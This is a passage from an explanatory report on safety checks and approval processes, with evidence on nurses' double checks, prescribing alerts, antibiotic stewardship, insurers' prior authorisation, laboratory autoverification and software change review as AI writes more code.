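*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses don't follow double-checking rules. The common reasons were interruptions, a heavy workload, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Junior nurses hesitated to bother senior ones or to question their work. Many nurses also made their own judgments about risk, in effect using informal risk tiers. They skipped the check for familiar drugs but asked for one when a calculation was hard.

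In a British children's hospital, nurses followed the double-checking procedure more than 90% of the time for 11 of 15 steps, but independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. They skipped this step most, although it most needs a second person's check. In a training exercise with opioids, described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step containing the error but missed it.

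Written policies often don't help. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined policies from 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. All required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78% required them for all children's medicines. Although 63% required the check to be independent, only 26% explained how to do that or why it matters. One medication safety officer said that nurses ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

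Training alone can fail as well. A neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia gave its nurses lectures, posters and a new standard procedure, but the share of dose calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues report that the main reasons were a shortage of available nurses and reluctance to interrupt busy ones. An American children's hospital had more success with checks on infusion pumps in its imaging service. It added the check to the pause that staff already took before each procedure, changed the electronic record to match and showed staff their results every week. Checks rose from 0% to 90% of cases and caught four programming errors, with no delay in more than 90% of cases. This probably worked better because two people were already beside the pump.

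Nurses have reasons to value double checks even when the checks catch few errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. Ninety-two per cent thought the added safety justified the resources, and 95% found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. Yet 28% said double checks in everyday practice were often a superficial routine, and 45% said both people sometimes made the same mistake. Double checks of controlled drugs also deter theft, a benefit that a study of medication errors would not measure.

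Three English trusts are about to try dropping routine double checks in six clinical services. Under the plan in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026), one nurse's check becomes the default and the electronic record no longer requires a second signature. New and temporary nurses can use a "supported single check", doing the check themselves and asking a colleague about one specific point, such as a difficult calculation. This closely resembles the optional checks that were associated with fewer errors in Sydney. The study will test whether a full trial is practical. It has no randomised comparison and excludes cancer wards.

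### A survey that points both ways

An Italian survey seems to contradict the case for checking selectively. *Medical error in neonatal units* (Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues, 2026) presents answers from 89 of 117 units that care for newborns. Of the 34 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of high-risk drugs only, 24 reported five or more medication errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 units that checked every drug. The odds of frequent errors were six times as high in the units that checked only high-risk drugs (95% confidence interval 2.11 to 18.6).

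Of the 24 units that did no second check, only nine reported frequent errors, a much lower share than among the selective checkers. If checking fewer drugs led to more errors, the units that checked none should have done worst, so it would be a mistake to conclude that selective checking causes errors.

The survey measured reported errors, and units differ in how well they find and report them. Units with an electronic reporting system had 4.75 times the odds of being in the high-error group, and units that allowed anonymous reports had 3.11 times the odds. Neither seems likely to cause mistakes. Units in northern Italy had 14.5 times the odds of units in the south and islands, which Massenzi and colleagues think may reflect differences in reporting. They didn't adjust their figures on selective checking for any of these differences. Most units also had no annual error report, so in 2022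 and 2023 their staff estimated how many errors had happened in 2020.

A cross-sectional survey records practices and outcomes at one time, so it can't show which came first. A unit may have begun checking its high-risk drugs because it had already had several errors. Halligan and colleagues suspect that English policies grew in this way, with each incident adding another drug to the list. The Italian figures can show how widely practices vary and which differences are worth testing in a proper trial, but they are not a basis for choosing between selective and universal checks.

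### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software checks every order for problems such as dangerous drug combinations, but doctors tire of its warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 such alerts in 2020.

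A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on its warning. In Medina, the most common reason doctors gave for overriding alerts was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did so, the alert worked even though the prescription went ahead. But some may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

Many overrides are also correct. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care doctors override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that about 84% of those overrides appear appropriate because the warnings are minor. Out of 100 alerts, doctors rightly dismiss about 76, wrongly dismiss 14 and heed ten. Even if all ten deserved attention, doctors would be missing more than half of the 24 alerts that mattered. Obeying the other 76 would lower the override rate, but it would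 be no better.

The obvious remedy is to show fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support* describes a large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept them. That still left about 12 alerts per admission, although only about four of the original 48 had been significant.

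Acceptance measures only what doctors do with alerts, but a Dutch trial looked at the drugs patients received. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which units switch to the new system at different times, in random order. After the switch, doctors saw only alerts highly relevant to intensive care. The trial covered nine units and 9,887 patients.

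*Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 drug administrations when staff saw fewer alerts. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* adds that staff monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. These results are some of the best evidence that removing warnings can make a check more effective. The shorter stays are harder to attribute to the reduction in alerts, since most of the risky combinations remained.

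Hospitals can also grade their alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports results from a specialist hospital that used three levels:

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.91% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |

These figures show how often each level of alert stopped a prescription, but not whether the alerts were right, because a correct prescription that is blocked also counts as intercepted. It took about 101 reminders to intercept one prescription. Whether the reminders are worth keeping depends on how long doctors look at them. At five seconds each, 101 reminders take about eight and a half minutes, which could be reasonable for preventing a serious mistake. Alert fatigue may be the larger problem, if doctors who get used to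 dismissing reminders start dismissing warnings too.

Narrow targeting can make doctors much more likely to accept alerts, particularly when the software has information they lack. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. When the patient had taken such a drug before, they accepted only 40%, presumably because many of those patients had come to no obvious harm. They accepted 96% of the 949 alerts for patients who hadn't. The software could have used prescription history to reword or omit the alerts for patients who had already taken such a drug.

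### Barcodes as a check within the task

A barcode system builds the check into giving the medicine. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software compares both with the prescription. This doesn't require a second nurse, whose check could be biased by hearing the name of the drug beforehand.

Poon, Keohane and colleagues observed 14,041 doses at a Boston hospital that was introducing barcode scanning together with electronic medication records (*Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, 2010). Errors other than wrong timing occurred in 11.5% of doses on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it. Potentially harmful errors of this kind fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Some of the reduction may have come from the electronic records rather than the scanning.

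Whether a medication system appears to save nurses time depends on which tasks researchers measure. Franklin, O'Grady and colleagues (2007) studied a London surgical ward that introduced electronic prescribing, automated drug storage and barcoded wristbands together. The average length of a drug round fell from 50 minutes to 40, but the share of nurses' time spent on medication tasks outside the rounds rose from 21.1% to 28.7%.

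Barcodes can also take over much of an existing double check. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses in two Dutch hospitals said scanning and electronic records completed five of the seven steps and saved time. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices that barcodes may be more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the patient, drug and dose, but that a second nurse may be better at noticing a wrongly programmed pump or a drug connected to the wrong line. On this advice, a hospital with barcodes could keep human double checks for infusions and drop many of the others.

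### The surgical checklist

The whole operating team takes part in the surgical safety checklist. The team stops three times, before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room, to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the sponge count. The pauses are short and everyone needed is already in the room, so there is little waiting.

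An early study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), compared 3,733 patients treated before hospitals in eight cities around the world introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could account for part of the change.

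Ontario then made hospitals report publicly on their use of a checklist, and almost all of them adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted its checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been chance, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%.

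The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape suggested that many Ontario teams weren't using the checklist properly. Hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is scrubbing in. Proper use takes training and local leadership, and three months may have been too short for either to have an effect. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, because their death rate before the checklist was lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it. Even with so many operations, the results rule out a halving of deaths but are compatible with a fall of up to about 20%, which would still be worthwhile.

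Results from South Carolina fit the idea that commitment matters. Haynes and colleagues (2017) reported that the death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the state's other hospitals. However, hospitals that volunteer for and complete such a programme are probably improving in other ways too, and the same problem affects the evidence on optional double checks in Sydney.

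The checklist is cheap enough that even a small benefit could pay for it. Semel, Resch and colleagues (2010) estimated that an American hospital with a major complication rate of at least 3% would save money once the checklist had prevented five major complications. A hospital that does 4,000 operations a year would prevent about 160 complications annually if its complication rate fell as much as it did in the first eight hospitals, but fewer than two if it fell only as much as Ontario's.

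## Approval beforehand, review afterwards and review by exception

Work has to wait until someone completes a double check or a surgical checklist. Other checks can happen after work has started, or cover only some cases. The closest thing to a test of how timing matters comes from antibiotics, because hospitals have tried both approval beforehand and review afterwards on the same drugs.

Antibiotic use encourages resistant bacteria, and between 30% and 50% of it is inappropriate. Many hospitals therefore have a stewardship team, usually pharmacists and infectious-disease physicians, to check prescriptions. Under *prior approval*, a doctor needs the team's permission before the pharmacy releases a restricted drug. Under *later review*, the doctor starts treatment at once, and the team looks at the case within a few days and recommends any changes.

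### Three antibiotic studies

*What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention* (Tamma, Avdic and colleagues, 2016) compared prior approval with later review at Johns Hopkins. For four months, two medical teams needed prior approval while two others had later review, and then the teams swapped. Antibiotic use fell when teams had later review and stayed about level when they needed approval. Median use was a quarter lower with later review than with prior approval.

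The quality of the prescriptions may explain this. On the first day, treatment departed from guidelines for 34% of patients under prior approval and 57% under later review. By the third day, the figures were 41% and 36%. Prior approval improved the first choice of drug but didn't require anyone to review it later. A drug that made sense on the first day may be unnecessary by the third, when the laboratory has identified the bacteria or found none.

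In *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019) planned a similar comparison in four North Carolina hospitals, with pharmacists as the reviewers. The hospitals refused to require permission before the first dose because their leaders believed clinicians wouldn't accept it and they had no infectious-disease specialist constantly available. Getting the remaining designs through the hospitals' own committees took a median of 95 days.

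In the version that the hospitals accepted, the patient could have the first dose before a pharmacist reviewed the order. Each hospital used this design for six months, and for another six months its pharmacists reviewed orders about 72 hours after they were placed. Pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 2,692 patients in all.

With later review, antibiotic use was about 4% lower than in the same months a year before, a fall of 40.1 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 71.7). A day of therapy is one patient receiving one antibiotic on one day. With the modified approval, use rose by 4.4 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 55.8 to a rise of 64.7, so the modified approval may have worked just as well.

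The reviews themselves differed more clearly. Pharmacists judged 41.0% of the antibiotics inappropriate at later review and 20.4% at the earlier check, though nobody verified their judgments. They had laboratory culture results in 52.8% of later reviews and 27.7% of earlier ones. Later review more often led to a narrower-spectrum drug or an end to treatment, while the earlier check more often led to a change in dose.

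Both designs took considerable staff time. Depending on the hospital, pharmacists spent a median of 5 to 19 hours a week on the work and still reached only 31% of eligible patients. Of the 80 doctors who answered a survey question about avoiding the check, 25 said they had chosen a different antibiotic at least once to avoid dealing with the pharmacist.

The University of Pennsylvania had the opposite experience with later review. *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Mehta, Haynes and colleagues, 2014) followed 55,336 patients over four years. During two years of prior approval, antibiotic use fell each month by 9.75 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days. In June 2009, the hospital lifted many of its restrictions and began reviewing prescriptions for three drugs afterwards. Antibiotic use then rose by 9.65 days per 1,000 patient-days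 each month, and patients stayed in hospital longer.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Pennsylvania stopped requiring approval for many drugs and reviewed only three, so some of the increase may have come from drugs that nobody was checking any more. That can't explain all of it, because use of two of the three reviewed drugs also rose. The Pennsylvania study had no comparison group, so anything else that changed at the hospital in those years could have contributed. The North Carolina hospitals had used neither design before, so their trial measured the effect of adding a check, whereas Pennsylvania replaced one. Johns Hopkins ran both designs at the same time on any antibiotic, which makes its comparison the fairest of the three.

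A hospital can also combine prior approval with later review. Anderson and colleagues cite a trial in 15 community hospitals in which antibiotic use fell most where later review was combined with strict prior approval overseen by specialists. American children's hospitals mostly combine the two, according to *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*. Only 5% rely mainly on prior approval and 53% mainly on later review, but 86% of those that rely mainly on later review still require approval for carbapenems, powerful antibiotics that hospitals try to hold in reserve.

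The benefits of later review may also end when the reviewers leave. In *Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention*, specialists at a university hospital spent six months discussing carbapenem prescriptions with doctors at the bedside. Inappropriate prescriptions fell by 11% in the first month, then rose by 14.9%, apparently once the visits ended.

### How much approval delays the first dose

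Patients who may have sepsis should receive antibiotics within an hour. *Impact of a restrictive antimicrobial policy on the process and timing* (2010) used a difference between day and night rules at Johns Hopkins to measure how often approval delayed treatment. During the day, doctors had to fax a form or phone a specialist before the pharmacy would release certain drugs. Between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., the first dose needed no approval. The table shows how many of 3,251 urgent orders took more than an hour to reach the patient.

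| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that needed approval by day | 46.1% | 38.8% |
| Drugs that never needed approval | 36.4% | 36.6% |

Drugs that never needed approval were late equally often by day and by night, so the time of day doesn't explain the difference. Approval probably delayed about seven in every hundred urgent orders past the hour. Most late doses would have been late anyway, which suggests the hospital had more to gain from fixing its pharmacy and nursing delays than from dropping approval. The study didn't track patients' outcomes, and it left out intensive care, where an hour may matter most.

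The study suggested exempting the first urgent dose from prior approval at all hours, but this can move the delay to a later dose. Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis lets doctors start some restricted drugs on a provisional order, but they need the infectious-disease team's approval to continue. *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process* found that the first dose after the provisional ones came at least 90 minutes late in 24% of the cases in which treatment continued. Exempting the first dose therefore helps only if someone decides whether to continue treatment before the next dose is due.

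### Insurers' prior authorisation

American health insurers use approval beforehand on a far larger scale. Under *prior authorisation*, a doctor must get the insurer to agree to pay before the patient receives a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans that insure 33 million people under Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans. In 2024, these insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

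People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some win because the doctor supplies a missing document, so we can't conclude that 80% of refusals are mistakes. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026) puts more weight on a 2022 audit, in which 13% of a sample of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests that year, more than the total number of appeals.

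Results are worse for some kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for short-term nursing care after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests and reversed 95% of the refusals that patients appealed. Refusal rates ranged from 0.4% to 23% across insurers, a gap that is hard to explain by differences between patients alone.

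Each request also takes working time in the doctor's office. *Prescription Drug Prior Authorization* (Carroll et al., 2026) reviewed studies that timed the work instead of asking people to remember it. The more reliable ones gave averages of 25 to 64 minutes of staff time per drug and labour costs of $21 to $49. An appeal took pharmacists 74 minutes in the one study that measured it. Doctors' estimates are lower. In a survey reported in the American Medical Association's *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises*, physicians estimated a weekly load of 40 requests and 13 hours, or about 20 minutes per request.

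In the same survey, 26% of physicians said that prior authorisation had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. This is weak evidence of how often harm occurs, because the association campaigns against prior authorisation as insurers now practise it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) describes a review of 25 American studies that linked prior authorisation to delayed care and preventable hospital stays. One of the more convincing studies, described by AcademyHealth, used insurance claims to follow people already stable on a cancer drug. When their plan introduced prior authorisation, their next refill came about 10 days later on average, and their odds of stopping the drug within four months were seven times those of similar patients.

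Prior authorisation saves money on what it targets. Medicare randomly assigns some people on low incomes to drug plans, which allowed economists to compare plans that restricted a drug with plans that didn't. Restrictions cut drug spending by about $96 per person per year and added about $10 in paperwork costs. But the $10 excludes the cost of doctors' paperwork. About half of the people diverted from a restricted drug took no drug at all, and nobody knows how many of them needed one.

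Checking first is most justified where money would otherwise be lost. When Medicare began requiring advance approval for repeated, scheduled ambulance rides, a service with a record of misuse, spending on them fell by 77% with no detectable harm to patients. Medicare's own insurance, which mostly pays first and checks later, did not require advance approval for skin substitutes, a type of wound covering. Its spending on them grew from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Private plans that restricted skin substitutes spent about 93% less on them for similar patients.

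### Deadlines, exemptions and AI

Recent reforms mostly try to make the check faster or rarer. Since January 2026, a rule from CMS (2024), the agency that runs Medicare, has required private Medicare plans and several other public programmes to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, and to give a specific reason for each refusal. Private Medicare plans previously had 14 days for standard requests. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* adds that insurers can sometimes extend the seven days to 14. The deadlines don't apply to drugs or to plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace.

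No one has yet evaluated the deadlines. An insurer can meet them by hiring reviewers or requiring approval for fewer treatments, but also by reading requests less carefully and refusing sooner.

Exempting doctors whose requests nearly always pass should save work without much risk, since reviewers would reject few of their requests anyway. Texas has tried this with "gold cards", but only 3% of the state's providers had qualified after three years. Providers must earn a separate exemption for each service with each insurer, and many probably never make enough requests of one kind to qualify. Medicare adopted a simpler rule in December 2025, which lets suppliers of certain medical equipment skip the check if at least 90% of their requests pass.

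Insurers also use AI to decide which requests need human review. About three-quarters of health plans in a national survey used AI to approve requests, and 8–12% used it to support refusals, according to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven states that restricted insurers' use of AI in coverage or payment decisions. Iowa's law, for example, lets AI do the initial review but not be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request on medical grounds.

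This is a form of review by exception. Legislators assigned clinicians to review refusals because a wrong refusal can deprive the patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. Clinicians may still miss the AI's mistakes. Physicians missed many planted errors when they checked draft messages, and an insurer's reviewer with a deadline may be no more careful.

Some states have tried to stop reviewers from simply signing off on AI-assisted refusals. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) explains that in Washington, since June, the reviewer has had to consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Utah will require independent medical judgment from January 2027. Neither rule guarantees reviewers the time to comply. Washington also requires insurers to report what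 share of their refusals AI assisted, and Maryland now requires quarterly figures on refusals, including whether AI played a part, according to Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*. Regulators would learn more if they could also see how often appeals reversed the AI-assisted refusals.

Routine approvals may not need AI. *Automating prior authorization without AI* (Myshko, 2026) describes a pilot by the company Surescripts in which software compared a patient's record with the insurer's criteria as the doctor signed the prescription. According to the company's own figures, approving a request took 18 seconds, and the share of requests that prescribers abandoned fell from 22% to 4%.

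### Laboratory results that no one reads first

Hospital laboratories use similar rules to decide which test results a specialist must see. Software releases a result to the doctor if it passes every rule and otherwise holds it for the specialist. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a system at a Turkish university hospital that runs about 270,000 tests a month. The specialist sees which rule stopped a result, which is more than a radiologist learns from an AI's risk score for a mammogram.

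Instrument flags catch technical faults, such as a clotted sample or a failed quality check. Range limits hold unusually high or low results. Other rules detect impossible combinations. Total bilirubin includes direct bilirubin, for example, so if the direct figure is higher than the total, one of them must be wrong.

The software also compares a result with the patient's previous one. Some change is normal, because instruments are imprecise and people's bodies vary from day to day. Let *a* be the instrument's variation and *b* the natural variation within one person, both as percentages. A change is suspicious if it exceeds:

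1.96 × √2 × √(*a*² + *b*²)

The formula includes √2 because both the old and new results can vary, and 1.96 sets the limit so that only about 5% of ordinary changes exceed it. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, used this method at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. For TSH, a hormone that controls the thyroid, *a* was 7.1% and *b* was 21.2%, which gives a limit of about 62%. A rise from 2 units to 3 would pass, while a rise from 2 to 3.5 would go to a person.

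After some adjustment, the Beijing system released 77.8% of specimens automatically, and the median time in the laboratory fell from 122.1 minutes to 88.6. The Turkish system released 71% of individual results but saved much less time, 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 for routine ones. One reason may be that it released all the results for only 21% of tubes, so a doctor who needed the whole set usually still had to wait for the specialist. If a tube needs five tests and each has an independent 71% chance of passing, all five will pass only 18% of the time.

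Errors are harder to measure than time. In the Beijing trial run, senior technologists rechecked 151 of the 4,540 specimens that the system had passed and found none that it should have held. That is reassuring, but the sample was small enough that the system could still have missed about 2%, or some 90 specimens. The system also raised false alarms. In a later sample of 381 held specimens, 36 had been held only because the range limits were too strict, and the laboratory relaxed the limits.

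Range limits can't catch an error that makes a sick person's result look normal. If someone swaps two patients' tubes, both results may be within range. Comparison with earlier results can reveal the swap, but only for patients who have been tested recently. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* cites research on more than 600,000 cases, which found that machine learning detected mixed-up samples much better than the usual comparison did.

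Machine learning may also leave people fewer results to review. The same paper cites a system that passed 89.6% of results with very few misses, and *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes another that passed 88.14% in blind testing. Fixed rules passed 78.86% of samples in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, but that laboratory ran different tests. A higher pass rate is an improvement only if misses don't rise with it.

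Setting up the rules takes a lot of work. The Turkish laboratory spent about six months validating its system test by test, on some 1.3 million results. That effort is easier to justify with 270,000 tests a month than with a few hundred.

### When to check first

A later review can prevent only the harm that hasn't happened yet. Suppose an error that nobody catches costs *K* in total, and *R* of that cost is still avoidable when the later review takes place. As before, *p* is the share of cases with an error. Let *s1* be the share of errors that a check beforehand catches and *s2* the share that a later review catches. Checking first also makes every case wait, including the correct ones, and *d* is the average cost of that wait. If both checks take the same working time, checking first is better when:

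*p* × (*s1* × *K* − *s2* × *R*) > *d*

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the error rate is 2%, each check catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error leads to a total loss of 420 minutes. If a later review can still avoid 90% of that loss, checking first saves only about 40 seconds more per case than checking later, and almost any harmful delay outweighs the saving. If a later review can avoid only 10%, checking first saves about six minutes more per case. These savings should be weighed against the harm that waiting does, which may be very different from the length of the wait. A six-hour delay can be harmless for an appointment letter but dangerous for a patient with sepsis who needs an antibiotic.

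This explains much of the antibiotic evidence. An unnecessarily broad antibiotic does much of its harm over days, and a doctor can stop it, so *R* is large. Delaying the first dose can be dangerous, so *d* is large too. Reviewers also judge better once the culture results are back, which raises *s2*. But an allergy check has to come before the drug, however urgent the infection, because a single dose can kill within minutes.

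Scheduled ambulance rides, by contrast, are especially well suited to approval beforehand. Patients book them in advance, so a check causes little delay, and money is hard to recover once a dishonest company has it. Approval beforehand is a poor fit for a cancer drug that a patient already takes, because interrupting treatment could do more harm than paying for another month. The insurer could pay for the next refill and review the case in the meantime.

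A doctor may act on a potassium level within minutes, so a laboratory has to check results before releasing them. Review by exception keeps this from delaying most results, because staff review only those that rules flag as suspicious. This works only because a laboratory can specify what a suspicious result looks like. When nobody can, as with an AI diagnosis that is plausible but wrong, the rules would miss the errors that matter.

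An unknown error rate is another reason to review decisions beforehand, at least at first. In Utah's pilot, physicians check only the first 250 AI prescription renewals in advance. Renewals suit later review fairly well because the patient already takes the drug and a doctor can usually stop it. But even if the physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but it is far too high for a drug that could cause a fatal bleed before anyone reviewed the case.

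## Review queues in software teams and for AI agents

Whether to check an action before it is taken depends partly on how much of the harm from an error people can undo, and in software they can often undo a lot. In DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, a survey by a Google research programme, 56.5% of respondents said they usually restore service within a day when a change goes wrong. But many companies still require a manager or committee to approve changes before they are released.

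### Approval from outside the team

The committee is usually called a *change advisory board*. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) asked software workers about a heavier approval process, in which a board or senior manager outside the team had to approve significant changes, and a lighter one that the team clearly understood. DORA then compared the answers with how quickly and reliably teams released software.

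DORA found that respondents whose organisations required outside approval for software changes, such as from a review board, were 2.6 times more likely to be among the lowest performers. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best. DORA found no evidence that outside approval, which is meant to prevent bad releases, was associated with a lower share of failed changes.

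Earlier surveys, from 2014 to 2017, had similar results. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post by Octopus Deploy, which sells release software, quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate* on these surveys. Outside approval was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery, but not with the failure rate.

According to DORA, approvals slow releases, so teams release changes in larger batches, which do more damage when something is wrong. The 2019 data supported this, but if this were the whole explanation, the earlier surveys should also have found more failures where there were approval boards. The evidence that boards cause delay is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause failures.

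Even the link with delay is only a correlation. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so some boards may be a result of poor performance. This could also hide a benefit, because if failure-prone companies set up boards that brought their failure rates down to average, a survey would find no correlation between boards and failure rates. Banks and hospitals face stricter rules on approvals than most companies, and may also have older software, which could slow their releases. Part of the link is also true almost by definition, because DORA's performance measure includes the time a change takes to reach users.

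Sending every change to a review board may be a bigger problem than having a board. *The New Change Management*, from the analyst firm Forrester, found no correlation between referring all changes to a board, whatever their risk, and better availability or fewer failures. Effective change management in general was strongly correlated with availability, though people whose systems rarely go down are probably more likely to call their process effective.

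Boards also seem to reject very few changes. The online reference sysdesign-wiki quotes a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million changes at financial firms. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some had not rejected any in 2019. But engineers may prepare a change more carefully when they know a board will see it, and approval rates don't measure that effect.

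DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch problems early and extra scrutiny for risky changes. This review satisfies the common rule that nobody may approve their own work. The change approval board would instead coordinate between teams and advise on large business decisions. DORA also suggests recording how long changes wait for approval and what share of low-, medium- and high-risk changes need it. A company that recorded this before and after ending board approval would learn more about its own approvals than it could from a survey.

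### When AI writes much of the code

Colleagues can review work quickly only if they have time, and AI gives them more to review. In DORA's 2025 survey, 90% of respondents used AI at work. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, sums up the result as higher throughput but often lower stability. According to TechTarget (2025), AI use was still associated with instability but no longer with slower delivery. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate the instability.

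Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to weak controls. Without strong automated tests and fast feedback, a team that makes more changes also breaks more things. Teams can be both fast and stable, since nearly 40% of DORA's respondents belonged to groups that combined good throughput with low instability. But rework is common, and nearly half said that more than 16% of their releases were unplanned fixes for bugs that affected users.

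DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the time spent reviewing AI-written code a "verification tax". It predicts that most organisations will become less productive for a while after adopting AI, partly because testing and approval can't keep up with the extra code. The report is a planning framework based on assumptions and contains no new survey.

Most recent figures on review times come from companies that sell tools for managing software work, and a growing review problem is good for their business. Faros, whose product tracks what companies get for their AI spending, reports the largest increase. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives a 441% rise in the median time a proposed change spends in review, based on data from 22,000 developers. The rise in Faros' 2025 data was 91%.

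A rise that large is plausible even if reviewers work as hard as ever. DX's *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026), from another vendor, reports that the average proposed change grew from 42 to 72 lines. If the number of changes stays the same and review time grows in proportion to their length, a reviewer who used to be busy half the day is now busy 86% of it. By the simple queue formula, each change then spends six times as long in review, including the wait. DX also warns that people are more likely to approve large changes without reading them properly, which would shorten the queue but let more errors through.

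Longer waits for review can cancel out the time saved by writing code faster. Opsera (2026), which sells a platform for managing software releases, says that AI roughly halves the time it takes to get a change ready for review, but that AI-written changes then wait 4.6 times as long. For example, a change that takes four hours to write by hand and waits two hours for review is ready for release after six hours. With AI, it would take two hours to write and wait more than nine. The programmer would save two hours of work, but the change would be ready about five hours later. Opsera blames a lack of trust in AI-written code, though reviewers may also put off these changes because they are longer.

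Opsera reported that AI-written code had 15–18% more security vulnerabilities per line, but that fewer bugs escaped detection before release. Automated tests are good at catching code that gives the wrong result, but insecure code often works correctly until someone attacks it. This is a reason to focus human review on security.

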